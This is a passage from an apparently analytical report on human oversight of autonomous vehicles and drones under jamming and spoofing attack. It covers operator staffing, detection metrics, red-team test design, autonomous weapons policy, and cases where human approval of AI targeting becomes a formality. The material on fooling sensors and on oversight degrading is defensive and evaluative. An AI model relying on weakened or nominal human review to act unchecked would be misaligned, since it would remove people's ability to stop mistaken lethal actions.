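An operator cannot usefully watch 50 camera feeds, so the control station has to summarise. The display should pick out the drones whose data differ most from the others', and list those the group has excluded, with the reason. Averages are a poor choice because one drone 300 metres off course shifts the average position of 50 by only six metres.

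Combining data from several vehicles can hide an attack. In another of Kaminsky and colleagues' experiments, three robots built a shared map while an attacker added a false obstacle and obscured a real hazard. An operator who saw only the merged map would have found it plausible. Showing which robot supplied each part, and where two robots disagree, would give the operator a way to check the map.

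The operator must also decide when to act. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* discusses cases in which a swarm reaches a new goal sooner if the operator waits before giving the command, because the robots are still settling after the last one. During an attack, however, waiting gives a compromised robot longer to mislead the others. A reasonable approach is to cut off the suspect robot's data at once and delay any new goal until the swarm has settled.

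Splitting the group makes sense when the operator knows that a member is feeding the others false data but cannot tell which one. It limits how far the data spreads, and the part that keeps misbehaving probably contains the source. But each part then needs separate attention. Using the figures for vehicles under attack from the earlier example, one person cannot supervise even two parts, so most parts should go into a fallback that needs no supervision, such as landing or holding, while the operator examines one at a time. If the members depend on one another to navigate, splitting may do more harm than the attack.

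### Staffing for the attacked case

Published staffing ratios vary widely because the work differs. Waymo has roughly one assistance worker on duty for every 43 cars in its fleet. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule. Remote driving needs far more people per vehicle. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), queues almost disappeared at 0.6 operators per vehicle, and losses rose steeply below that ratio.

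A ratio of operators to vehicles that works on an average day can be far too low when many vehicles call at once. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates staffing with Erlang C, a standard call-centre formula for the chance that a caller has to wait. If every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all called at once, there would be more than seven calls for every operator in the country.

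Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, instead set staffing by the chance that large batches of requests exceed capacity. When requests are independent, a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff because the peaks from different cars rarely coincide, but an attack that makes them coincide removes this advantage.

In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of 3,000 cars makes one request per car per hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. This keeps 25 people busy on average. With 35 on duty, about 4% of requests have to wait, according to the Erlang C formula. Then 400 cars request help at once, and each needs a minute. Only ten of the 35 people are free, so the backlog takes 40 minutes to clear.

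| Case | People on duty | Cars per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, about 4% wait | 35 | 86 |
| 400 extra requests, cleared in 2 minutes | 225 | 13 |
| The same, but the cars can safely wait 10 minutes | 65 | 46 |
| Cleared in 2 minutes after one group answer settles 80% of them | 65 | 46 |

Each row after the first includes the 25 people busy with ordinary requests as well as those needed for the backlog. Giving cars somewhere harmless to wait, or settling most requests together, helps as much as having 160 more people on duty. A company should therefore work out how long its cars can safely wait before it decides how many people to hire. Waymo's ratio is close to those in the last two rows, but its request rate is secret, so the ratio does not show that its staffing would be adequate.

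Sharing vehicles among a team also helps when an attack hits only part of a fleet. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, from NASA, considers teams of pilots who jointly manage many aircraft. Suppose ten operators each have four of the survey drones, and someone attacks all four that belong to one operator. Those four drones need the full attention of 2.4 people, which one operator cannot give. If the ten operators share all 40 drones, they are busy about 75% of the time, only slightly above the level at which performance suffers. However, they then more often have to take over a drone they have not been following.

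To cover any remaining shortfall, a company needs a reserve, such as qualified supervisors who can start answering within minutes, and a rule for reducing the load. In the blackout, Waymo suspended its rides almost an hour after requests surged. A company could instead stop accepting passengers in an area as soon as the predicted wait exceeds the longest safe wait. An adversary could trigger this rule deliberately, and the pranksters forced a similar shutdown with 50 phones, but losing service for an evening is better than having cars block ambulances. Police and fire crews also need a telephone line with its own staff, because their calls rise at the same time as the cars' requests.

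San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with public agencies. Those exercises should include a surprise batch of simulated requests during an ordinary shift, because a plan that assumes everyone is ready at the start doesn't account for the delay in calling in reserve staff.

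## Measuring performance under threat

A surprise exercise can show whether oversight works, but only if its organisers decide beforehand what to measure. Suppose a company attacks its own simulated fleet during an ordinary shift and reports that operators responded within 30 seconds in 90% of cases. A regulator cannot judge that figure without knowing when timing began, whether the responses were correct, and how often operators responded when there was no attack.

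### From detection to recovery

Eight measures cover an attack from its first effects to the return to normal work. Each can look good while oversight is failing.

| Measure | What testers record | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of attacks the operator reports | An operator who reports an attack at every oddity scores 100% |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of attacks whose cause the operator identifies | A right answer may come too late, and a wrong one may still lead to a safe action |
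| Response time | Time until the operator acts | It rewards haste and may leave out people who never acted |
| Decision quality | Judges' rating of the action | Judges who know the outcome tend to overrate lucky decisions |
| Harm avoided | Damage, compared with the same attack and no operator | Serious harm is rare, so a small test usually finds none |
| Mission completed | Share of missions that reach their goal | An operator who ignores every warning completes most missions |
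| Recovery time | Time until normal work resumes | A fast return may put a compromised vehicle back into service |
| Workload | Task load, and how heavy it feels | An operator who has missed the attack may feel relaxed |

Response time is especially easy to misreport. Suppose that a visible mismatch between map and camera appears 40 seconds after spoofing begins, a detection aid gives a warning at 70 seconds, and the operator stops the vehicle at 100. The response time is 100 seconds if counted from the start of the spoofing, 60 from the mismatch and 30 from the warning. The 100-second figure determines how far the vehicle strayed. Averages can also mislead if they leave out operators who never respond. If six operators out of ten respond after 10 seconds and the other four never do, the average among those who responded is 10 seconds, which looks better than a group in which all ten respond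 after 25. Reporting the share of operators who had acted by each deadline is safer.

A fast response may also be a poor one. Hard braking, for example, can make a takeover quick but endanger the car behind. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 57 drivers took over a simulated car seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far the driver's ability exceeded the demands of the task. A display that speeds operators up may therefore do little to improve their decisions. The paper also cites earlier work in which drivers' ratings of their own takeovers disagreed with the recorded driving, so a test needs both measures.

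A practical standard for diagnosis is whether the operator learned enough to choose a remedy. DTE&A, the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development, expects a system to report enough facts about a cyber event for a person or other software to mitigate it. An operator who reports that the satellite position is wrong but the camera and inertial system agree meets that standard, even if they don't name the attack.

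Kim and colleagues proposed describing each recovery option by how long it takes and how much of the system works afterwards. If a drone's job is to find wounded soldiers, regaining 60% of its functions in one minute may be more useful than regaining 95% in eight minutes. If options were compared only by recovery time, the faster one would rank higher on every mission.

Evaluators should subtract the harm that interventions cause from the harm they avoid, because recalling a healthy drone disrupts its mission. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers testing under physical, cyber and electronic attack, requires reports to include any damage that defensive actions do to operations.

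Every report needs to define "workload" because its meaning varies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, uses it for how much work the system can handle, whereas psychologists usually mean the burden on the person. Bodily signs of that burden are not a substitute for measuring performance. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) recorded drivers' heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity while they did extra tasks in a simulator. The tasks only slightly affected how drivers controlled the car, while the bodily measures showed a more variable pattern.

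### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, measures an operator's ability to distinguish attacks from non-attacks separately from their readiness to report an attack. The distinction matters because an operator could, without looking at the screen, achieve a perfect hit rate by calling every warning an attack or avoid all false positives by calling none an attack.

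The theory assumes that each check gives the operator some evidence of an attack, and that the strength of this evidence follows a bell curve with a higher average when there is an attack than when there isn't, but the same spread. The operator reports an attack when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two averages.

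*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, the share of real attacks the operator reports. *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases the operator reports as attacks. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is zero.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on position checks, *H* was 78% and *F* was 16%. Since *z*(0.78) is 0.772 and *z*(0.16) is −0.994, *d′* is 0.772 + 0.994, or about 1.77. Guessing would give a *d′* of zero. The bias, *c*, is −½ (0.772 − 0.994), or about 0.11. A positive *c* means a threshold above the midpoint, so the participants leaned slightly towards saying "no attack".

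Operators with the same sensitivity can produce very different hit rates:

| Operator's tendency | Hit rate | False-positive rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to report an attack | 90% | 31% | 1.77 | −0.40 |
| As in the experiment | 78% | 16% | 1.77 | 0.11 |
| Slow to report an attack | 61% | 7% | 1.77 | 0.60 |

If a training course raises the hit rate from 78% to 90%, the trainees may have learned only to report more often. The false-positive rate shows whether they have.

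Bias is not a fault in itself, because the best threshold depends on how common attacks are and what each mistake costs. If *p* is the share of warnings that are real, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

best *c* = (1 / *d′*) × ln [ (1 − *p*) / *p* × cost of a false report / cost of a missed attack ]

If 5% of warnings are real and a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false report, the best *c* is about 0.36. An operator with that *c* would catch 70% of attacks and wrongly report 11% of harmless cases. The participants' *c* of 0.11 leans towards "no attack", but they would still report attacks a little too readily for that setting.

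These formulas need more data than people tend to expect. Each participant in the experiment judged eight real and seven false warnings, which would leave a margin of roughly ±1.5 on one person's *d′*. A company could not rank its staff on a test that short. The formula also gives no finite *d′* for a perfect score, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and half a false positive to the counts, and one case each to the totals of real and false warnings. Someone who judged all 15 warnings correctly then gets a *d′* of about 3.1.

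The formulas also work only with separate cases that can be counted. An hour spent watching a drone with no warnings has no obvious number of "harmless cases", and splitting the hour into shorter intervals makes the false-positive rate look lower. For continuous watching, testers should report false alarms per hour and the time taken to notice each attack.

### What the operator adds

A mission may succeed under attack without any contribution from the operator. To isolate the operator's contribution, testers have to run the vehicle with and without an operator, and with and without an attack. The completion rates below are invented.

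| | No attack | Attack | Loss caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy alone | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| With an operator | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| Gain from the operator | 2 points | 30 points | |

The operator raises the completion rate by 2 percentage points in calm conditions and by 30 under attack. A company that tested only in calm conditions might conclude that it does not need operators. A company that tested only with operators present would see completion fall from 97% in calm conditions to 80% under attack, and might blame the operators even though they had prevented most of the loss.

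The operator's benefit under attack would also be hard to see in everyday records. If the operator adds 2 points on ordinary missions and 30 on attacked ones, and one mission in a hundred is attacked, the average gain is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 30, or about 2.3 points, of which only 0.3 comes from the attacked missions.

Comparing a vehicle with and without an operator is fair only if the vehicle without one is set up to work alone. If testers just remove the operator, a vehicle designed to stop and wait for an answer will fail every mission in which it stops. Testers should instead give it the best fallback behaviour available for an unsupervised vehicle. The attacker should also be free to choose different attacks with and without an operator, since some attacks, such as a run of false alarms, work only against a person.

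The gain of 30 points is a net figure. Out of 100 attacked missions, the operator might have rescued 35 that the autonomy would have lost and spoiled five that it would have completed. A simulator can run each mission with and without the operator and show which outcomes changed. The five spoiled missions are probably the most useful to study, because better training or a clearer display might save them without any change to the vehicle.

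If the control station has a detection aid, evaluators should also run the test with the aid on and with it off. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the 30 points came from the operator, the aid or the two together.

### What 60 clean runs can prove

Suppose an operator and vehicle complete 60 runs under attack without a failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 60 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be close to one failure in 20. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure among the 60 runs would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%.

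The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Sixty runs by six operators provide much more information about those six than about the rest of the staff. If runs by the same person are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the 60 runs provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 13%.

The 5% limit is even weaker against an adversary, because it describes an average over the tester's mixture of attacks, while a capable attacker will look for the most effective kind and use only that. If the 60 runs covered six kinds of attack, with ten runs of each, ten clean runs leave room for a failure rate of up to 26% against any one kind. The 60 runs give no statistical limit for an attack that nobody tested.

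Comparisons also need enough runs. With 60 runs in each of the four conditions above, the 30-point gain under attack would have a margin of error of about ±16 points, so it would still clearly be a gain. The 2-point gain in calm conditions would have a margin of ±7, so the operator might actually be making results slightly worse. About 40 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect the larger gain, and about 1,500 to detect the smaller one.

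### Random trials, guided searches and live red teams

Random trials are the right method for estimating a rate. In these trials, software varies the conditions and runs the mission many times. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends varying the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and the vehicle, such as noise in its sensors. People still choose the range for each condition, and the guidebook warns that a careless choice can skew the results. The resulting failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers specified.

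A guided search looks for failures rather than measuring how often they occur. The guidebook describes tools that search for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the vehicle's behaviour, because the limits of safe operation often lie there. A guided search, like Zoox's search for harmful guidance, finds weaknesses far faster than random trials but depends on an accurate simulation.

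Guided searches are hard to run with human operators, since nobody can sit through 50,000 variations. Testers can instead run the search with a simple computer model of the operator, for example one that responds after a typical delay and makes errors at measured rates, and then give the few dozen worst cases to real operators. Where the real operators do much better or worse than the model, the testers correct the model and search again.

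A live red team is a group of specialists who play the adversary and can change tactics when the operator recognises the attack. The Department of Defense's survivability manual separates cooperative tests, in which testers try to defeat a system's defences under agreed conditions, from adversarial tests, in which they attack while a unit carries out its mission. Only adversarial tests test oversight properly, because the operator has other work to do when the attack comes. Testers must represent the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action.

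Red teams are scarce and expensive, so they produce only a handful of detailed cases, too few to give a reliable rate. Their success also depends on their skill, so defeating a weak team proves little about a system. The guidebook acknowledges that assumptions about how adversaries behave may not match real threats. Safety rules further limit live attacks, so testers sometimes use "white cards", with which a referee declares that something has happened, such as an intruder gaining access. The manual requires reports to disclose every white card and its effect on the results.

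A sensible order is to search for failures first, estimate failure rates with random trials that include the kinds of failure found, and then have a red team look for what both methods missed. After each fix, testers should repeat the attack that caused the failure and some of the earlier runs, in case the fix has broken something else.

### How realistic the test was

People watch for an attack when they know one is coming. The drivers in Liang and colleagues' study knew about takeover requests, practised beforehand and received a request in every session, between 30 and 60 seconds after the start. The researchers excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers because drivers took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switches modes. A test of oversight should keep early interventions in the results, since an early intervention may be a false alarm or the best possible response.

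The remedy is to make attacks rare and unannounced, but this requires many more shifts. If one shift in 20 includes an attack, collecting 60 attacked shifts takes 1,200 shifts in total. A partial remedy that requires fewer shifts is to report each person's first attack separately, because it is the only one that can surprise them.

Unannounced tests during real operations need safeguards. Staff should know that such tests take place, though not when, and a colleague who is aware of the test should be able to stop it at once. An operator may also mistake a real attack for a drill, so operators should treat every attack as real until the test leader says otherwise.

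In experiments, including the one on position checks, often about half the warnings are real. Kim and colleagues planned 12 drone scenarios: three with both an attack and an alert, three with only an attack, three with only an alert, and three with neither. Giving missed attacks and false alarms equal weight suits a laboratory, but it makes an attack just as likely without an alert as with one. The alert therefore carries no information, and an observant pilot would learn to ignore it. The plan also varies ten factors across only 12 scenarios, which is enough to detect strong influences but not to isolate how an alert changes what a pilot does during an attack, which is what a designer most needs to know.

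Student volunteers are easier to recruit than working operators, but they lack the good and bad habits that training builds, such as following a procedure that would save the flight or dismissing a certain alarm. Official American tests use trained operators, including the specialists who defend the networks. Even then, the system can look better than it is if the unit sends its best crew, so testers should draw people from the ordinary roster, including the night shift.

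Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which may make participants reckless or less anxious. This matters less for remote operators than for drivers, since remote operators are not in danger in their real work either. But the simulator does not make them responsible for other people or for an expensive machine. Flying a real drone over an empty range, with a safety pilot ready to take over, restores some of that responsibility.

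The choice of scenario can affect measured performance more than the factor under study. In Azimi and colleagues' experiment, drivers responded faster and more steadily to a stationary crash than to a pedestrian, and this difference was larger than the effect of the extra tasks. A supplier could improve its published response times by testing with the easier hazard. Comparisons between two control stations therefore mean little unless both were tested with the same scenarios.

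### What official guidance asks for

American guidance is detailed about what to record but much less developed on how to measure the operator's performance. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook states that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. It does match the test to the operator's role. With a human in the loop, testers focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. With a human on the loop, they check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. With nobody in the loop, they check whether the system stays within its instructions.

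Under the manual on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, testers also measure the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors", which bears directly on oversight. They assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does outside its expected performance range. But the manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. It therefore does not cover aids such as FleetAgent, which uses a language model to rank vehicles for the operator.

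The survivability manual has the most useful reporting rules. For a cyber-attack, testers record who or what detected it, how long detection took and which detections were false. They also record what prompted each response, whether it was appropriate, how long it took and whether it worked. For an electronic attack, they report how long the jamming took to do harm and the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the strength of the jamming relative to the wanted signal at the receiver. Without that ratio, a link reported to have survived jamming may have faced only a weak jammer several kilometres away.

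The newest document, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), covers cyber testing during development and has been in force since 25 February 2026. According to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026), the manual requires these tests from early research through to updates after deployment. This suits autonomous vehicles because a software update can change how a vehicle behaves under attack and make earlier test results obsolete.

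The Pentagon lacks some of the equipment and people needed to follow the guidance. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from DOT&E, the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, calls for more jammers and more types of jammers on its ranges, including ones that jam GPS and data links. It also asks for more trained red teams and for permanent test areas where several uncrewed systems can operate together. The office plans to study how recent cuts to the testing workforce have affected its expertise.

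### Testing in the open air at Jammertest

Civilian teams can rarely test against real interference, because almost every country bans jamming and spoofing. The main exception is Jammertest, a week of deliberate interference each September on the Norwegian island of Andøya, where mountains to the east shield the mainland and open sea lies to the west. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025).

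*Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the test organisers, describes four test areas. One has high-power jamming and advanced spoofing, and another has small jammers of the kind sold illegally online. A third is for vehicles driving in convoy, with jammers inside or outside the cars. The fourth is the local airport, where aircraft, helicopters and drones fly instrument approaches under jamming. The spoofing includes coherent attacks, in which the false signals closely match the timing of the real ones, so a receiver treats them as a continuation of the real signals. Incoherent attacks suddenly present the receiver with a different set of satellites and are easier to detect.

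The public test catalogue makes results comparable from year to year. After the tests, participants receive a log of what the organisers actually transmitted, including departures from the plan, which a team could use to time an operator's response to the second. But the organisers announce the start and stop of every test by radio, chat and data feed. This is sensible for safety, but it would invalidate a test of whether people notice an attack. To test oversight, a team would have to keep the announcements from the operator while a colleague listened to them.

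Most Jammertest participants come to test receivers, and a tougher receiver does not guarantee better supervision. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a component may not reflect how the whole system performs in use. The organisers would like "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point, but the head of the event, Tomas Levin, says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* that the goal is for "every receiver" to be "knocked out at some point during the campaign". If the event meets that goal, no product survives every test, so a buyer should ask which tests the product passed and at what power.

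Published results may also be skewed towards favourable ones, because the organisers do not collect participants' vulnerabilities and rely on them to publish what they find. Even so, TechSpot reports that Jammertest participants share results with one another, whereas the US restricts information from its equivalent military tests more tightly. ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, a two-year project that began in September 2026, will record the interference at the event. If a laboratory can replay those recordings, it could expose dozens of operators to the same real interference without warning them, which is not possible during the one-week event on Andøya.

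### What a credible test report must state

- The versions of the vehicle software, control station and detection aid, and every departure from the test plan.
- Who the operators were, how testers chose them, what training they had and what they knew about the attacks beforehand.
- The type, strength and timing of each attack, and anything the testers simulated or merely declared.
- Whether the attacks came from random trials, a guided search or a red team, and which plausible attacks nobody tested.
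- The number of operators and runs in each of the four conditions, with margins of error, and the reason for every excluded run.
- Hits, misses, false reports and correct dismissals as counts, with false alarms per hour where operators watched continuously.
- When each clock started, and how many operators never responded.
- Task load, missions completed, recovery times and all harm, including harm from needless interventions.
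- The cause of each failure, and whether the fix held when testers repeated the attack.

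## What further risks a hostile setting creates

Jamming gives designers a reason to remove the human operator, because a vehicle that makes its own decisions can keep working when the link is lost. This may save the mission, and sometimes the operator's life, but nobody can then call the vehicle back if it makes a mistake.

### From a jammed link to an independent weapon

The argument for moving decisions aboard has four steps:

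1. An adversary can cut the link, and will do so when the vehicle most needs its operator.
2. A vehicle that waits for a person's decision cannot do its job while the link is down.
3. The unfinished job costs more than the mistakes the software would make by itself.
4. The software should therefore make the decision.

This is convincing for navigation. A drone in the air has to go somewhere, so making no decision does not keep it safe. Mistakes mostly delay the drone or lead to its loss, and camera-based software can already track a drone's position over built-up land without satellite signals.

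The use of force is different because holding fire is nearly always an option. If attacking the wrong person is 50 times as bad as letting a real target go, an attack makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50 in 51, or about 98%. A human has to meet the same standard, but reliably avoiding hills and jammers does not show that software can tell a soldier from a farmer. Anyone who wants software to make a particular decision has to compare how bad each possible error would be for that decision.

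| Decision while the link is down | If the vehicle does nothing | If the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fly round a jammer | It may lose its way or crash | It wastes time or flies over the wrong place |
| Stop an incoming drone | The drone may kill people on the ground | It may hit a friendly aircraft |
| Finish a dive on a target a person chose | The weapon may come down somewhere else | The scene may have changed since the choice |
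| Choose a new target | The target escapes | It may kill a civilian |

So it is consistent to accept autonomy in navigation and reject it in the choice of targets. The two are harder to separate in a one-way attack drone because the last stretch of its navigation is the attack. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, although human operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive.

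When a person has chosen the target and the software only finishes the approach, the attack is easy to justify if the dive lasts five seconds. But if a drone can follow a lorry for five minutes while its link is jammed, the lorry may drive into a market, and nobody can call off the attack. The time since a person last saw the scene therefore matters as well as who chose the target.

### Drones that reroute without waiting

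In a flight test reported in July 2026, two American companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, moved a navigation decision from the operator to software. One drone detected and analysed radio emissions on a test range and shared the results over a network. Shield AI's software then rerouted other drones in flight through a safe zone without an operator's intervention. According to CHIP, a Polish technology site, a person can still set the mission's goal, but no operator had to study the signals, draw a new route and send it to each aircraft.

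РБК-Україна's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* ("Drones have begun to make decisions without a human") says in its first paragraph that the drones neutralise threats, but the steps it lists are detecting, sharing and rerouting, and nobody fired anything. However, CHIP notes that the drones' radio modules can also carry out electronic attacks. Classifying a transmitter as something to avoid is already close to proposing it as a target, so the limit on what happens next has to come from the rules the designers set.

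РБК-Україна relies on L3Harris's press office, and neither account gives the number of drones, the time saved or how often the software misclassified a signal. The test shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work against someone trying to fool it. When aircraft share reports, one false detection can also redirect several of them. An operator could limit the damage by marking areas before take-off that no automatic detour may cross, such as a town or a border. The control station should show which emission caused each change of route.

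### Hunted operators in Ukraine

Jamming is only one of the pressures towards autonomy in Ukraine. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has struck Ukrainian forces well behind the front, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes 24 to 72 hours, and frontline units operate at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength.

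Drones are easier to get than operators. A one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine allocated $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. Even with perfect links, there would be too few operators to give each drone much attention.

Protecting operators does not require weapons that choose their own targets, though. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, aims in the near term to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate objective. In late 2025, armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. Distance protected those operators, but controlling a vehicle from farther away depends on a longer chain of links, which gives an adversary more places to interfere. Moving operators away from danger can therefore create another reason to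 do without them.

The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the weapon in its final approach. This is fairly strong evidence that jamming does not automatically lead to software choosing targets. It is weaker evidence about the future, since Ukraine's leaders intend to increase autonomy.

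### When approval becomes a formality

The same article makes a more worrying claim, that human approval can continue in name after the conditions that made it meaningful are gone. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions, but the article raises the question of whether exhausted staff can do more than rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

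Twelve thousand detections a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. At 30 seconds each, it would take 100 hours, which two or three people could cover, though probably not well. The article doesn't give the number of reviewers or the time they spend, and Ukrainian forces will not attack everything that Avengers finds. Approval could therefore become a formality, but these figures don't establish that it has. The article says observers have already seen rubber-stamping elsewhere, including in Gaza, but gives no measurements.

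Reviewers who approve 99% of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be looking, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether they are checking. A better test is to add known errors to the queue during an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 45 out of 50, they add a real check, but if they reject only three, removing them would hardly change the results, and keeping them would mainly provide someone to blame for errors.

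A poor link makes the problem worse because an operator who sees only a list of objects, without the video, can't check whether the software has identified a target correctly. A system that falls back from video to object lists under jamming should therefore also stop operators from approving new targets, even though the lists are good enough for choosing a route.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each shot, is the best case for giving up that approval. The target is a machine, it arrives within seconds, and a delay during a mass attack could lead to deaths. People still decide in advance where and when the interceptor may operate, and they have to keep friendly aircraft out of its way.

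### Two views of human judgment

Those who favour more autonomy say that it protects operators and keeps weapons useful without a link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says people expect autonomous weapons to work where degraded or blocked communications would stop other systems. Autonomy may also make weapons more precise in one limited sense, because a drone that can hold its course to a chosen target after jamming begins is less likely to hit something else. That is a reason to improve guidance, but it is little evidence of how well software chooses targets.

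An article in War on the Rocks goes further and objects to all the "loop" terms. It argues that they imply continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the judgment that matters comes before anyone deploys the weapon. This is right about a missile that flies for two minutes, but much less persuasive for a drone that searches an area for three hours, because civilians may arrive after the commander has authorised the attack. An operator's approval of a path round a parked lorry becomes outdated in the same way.

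In their 2026 joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability for violations. The Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot tell wounded or surrendering soldiers from those still fighting, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. Both worries are more serious in a contested setting, where an adversary may be falsifying the sensor data these weapons rely on.

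False data can deceive people too, so requiring a person's approval does not fully answer the critics. Approval protects civilians only if the operator has reliable information, enough time to examine it and real freedom to refuse. When the task is intercepting drones, those conditions are often impossible to meet and the risk to civilians is comparatively small, so supervised autonomy is reasonable. The critics have the stronger case on weapons that search for people, which should not fire when those conditions are not met.

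### What Directive 3000.09 requires when contact fails

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind and does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

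The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting and attacking targets after losing contact, unless an authorised operator had already chosen them. The 2023 version has no such clause. A weapon built to choose new targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode, so three senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the old version, so the practical change is smaller than it looks. But designers no longer have a plain rule and must work out how to classify the weapon.

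A more general requirement still covers many cases of jamming. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator, and if jamming has cut the link, it can only end the attack. Spoofing defeats this protection more easily, because a weapon with a false position may calculate that it is still inside the permitted area after it has left.

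The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, including those that strike equipment, not people, to protect occupied bases against mass attacks. It defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. It lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a weapon does not count as supervised if its only stop command travels over a radio link that an enemy can jam, though the directive does not say so explicitly. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

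The directive may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 text is still the published one. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI while acknowledging the need for oversight of autonomous weapons.

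American policy appears to be moving toward greater autonomy. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the assurance is compatible with the doctrine but doesn't indicate whether humans will remain in the loop.

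O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If the provision became law, the Pentagon could not remove the requirement by revising a directive.

A separate risk is that nobody monitors these systems after deployment, which would make a supervisor's authority to stop a weapon of little use. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach those guidelines had filled three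 of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to describe all 300, and some were at an early stage.

### The UN talks of November 2026

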